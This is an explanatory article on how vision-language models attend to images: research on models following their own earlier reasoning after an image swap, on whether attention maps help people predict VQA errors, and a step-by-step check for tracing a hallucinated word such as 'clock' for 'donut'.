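Models that reason at length often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the image affects what the model writes next. They made 800 pairs of similar images that require different answers to the same question. They had a model reason about one image, replaced it with the other, appended to the model's reasoning a sentence about checking the image again, and let the model continue. In a second version, the user asked for the check in a new turn instead.

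| Accuracy on the new image | Alone | After the model's own sentence | After the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The "Thinking" versions, which Qwen trained for long reasoning, lost the most accuracy. Accuracy fell further as Shi and colleagues kept more of the old reasoning. This is direct evidence that a model can follow its earlier words even when they contradict the image, since it could answer correctly when given only the new image. The models wrote sentences similar to the added one in 87 to 97 percent of their answers, and swapping the image at those points gave similar or lower accuracy.

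Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to too little attention on the image. In one layer of the largest Thinking model, the share of attention on the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 (apparently percent) after the model's own sentence and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The first increase was about half the second, but the final levels were fairly close, and in another layer they were almost equal. Yet accuracy differed by 51 points, so the total weight on the image is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The total also doesn't show where in the image the weight fell.

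The amount of attention has some effect. When Shi and colleagues doubled the weights on image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, recovering a little under half of the loss.

Attention on other parts of the prompt can matter too. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs' tendency to answer "yes" indiscriminately and substantially reduced it by moving attention from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, to the image and the rest of the text.

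### Whether maps help people predict a model

If maps gave people a correct intuition about a model's mistakes, those who saw them should be better at predicting when it will fail. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, with 280 online workers and a model that answered questions about photographs. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw one question with 100 photographs and used the first 50 for practice.

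Attention maps made no statistically significant difference to how well workers predicted the model's failures or its answers. Telling workers after each practice photograph what the model had done raised their accuracy from 63 to 76 percent for predicting failures, and from 21 to 51 percent for predicting answers. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noted that when they tried the task themselves, they easily imagined patterns in the explanations.

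A later study suggests why the maps did not help. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that people predicted a model's success 57.2 percent of the time without maps and 56.9 percent with them. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant region. But the maps matched human attention about equally well for right and wrong answers, with average correlations of 0.32 and 0.31. In one example, the map highlighted a dump truck, but the model called it a pickup.

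Ray and colleagues then added an error map, which highlights regions that a second network associates with mistakes. Together with a better choice of attention head, this raised people's accuracy to 60.0 percent. Their accuracy rose from 49 to 60 percent on wrong answers but fell from 64 to 60 percent on correct ones. Because the study changed both maps at once, it does not show how much the error map contributed. Both user studies used models much weaker than current ones, whose mistakes may be harder or easier to anticipate.

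### Checking one suspect word

The following checks start with an attention map and look for a likely cause of a wrong word. They compare the wrong word, such as "clock", with the correct one, "donut". If a hallucinated object has no correct counterpart, they can use the most probable word that fits the photograph instead.

1. **Map.** Draw the map from the row that produced "clock", correct it for attention sinks, and note whether it falls on the donut or elsewhere.
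2. **Image share.** Record how much of the row's weight falls on the image outside the sinks. A low share is only a hint that the earlier text mattered more.
3. **Deletion with a control.** Keep the earlier words fixed, cover the bright region, and record the lead of "clock" over "donut". Do the same for another region of equal size and shape. If the map missed the donut, cover the donut as well.
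4. **Image swap.** Keep the earlier words and replace the photograph with a similar one in which the woman holds a clearly visible donut, then with one in which she holds something else, such as a phone.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The map is bright elsewhere, and covering that place removes the lead of "clock" | Evidence from the wrong place |
| Covering the donut removes the lead, and the model writes "donut" for the clearer photograph | A misidentified object |
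| "Clock" stays ahead in every version of the photograph | The earlier words |

Causes can combine, so partial changes in the lead should be common. If "clock" stays ahead throughout, the next step is to keep the original photograph, change the earlier words one at a time, and see which change lets "donut" overtake it.
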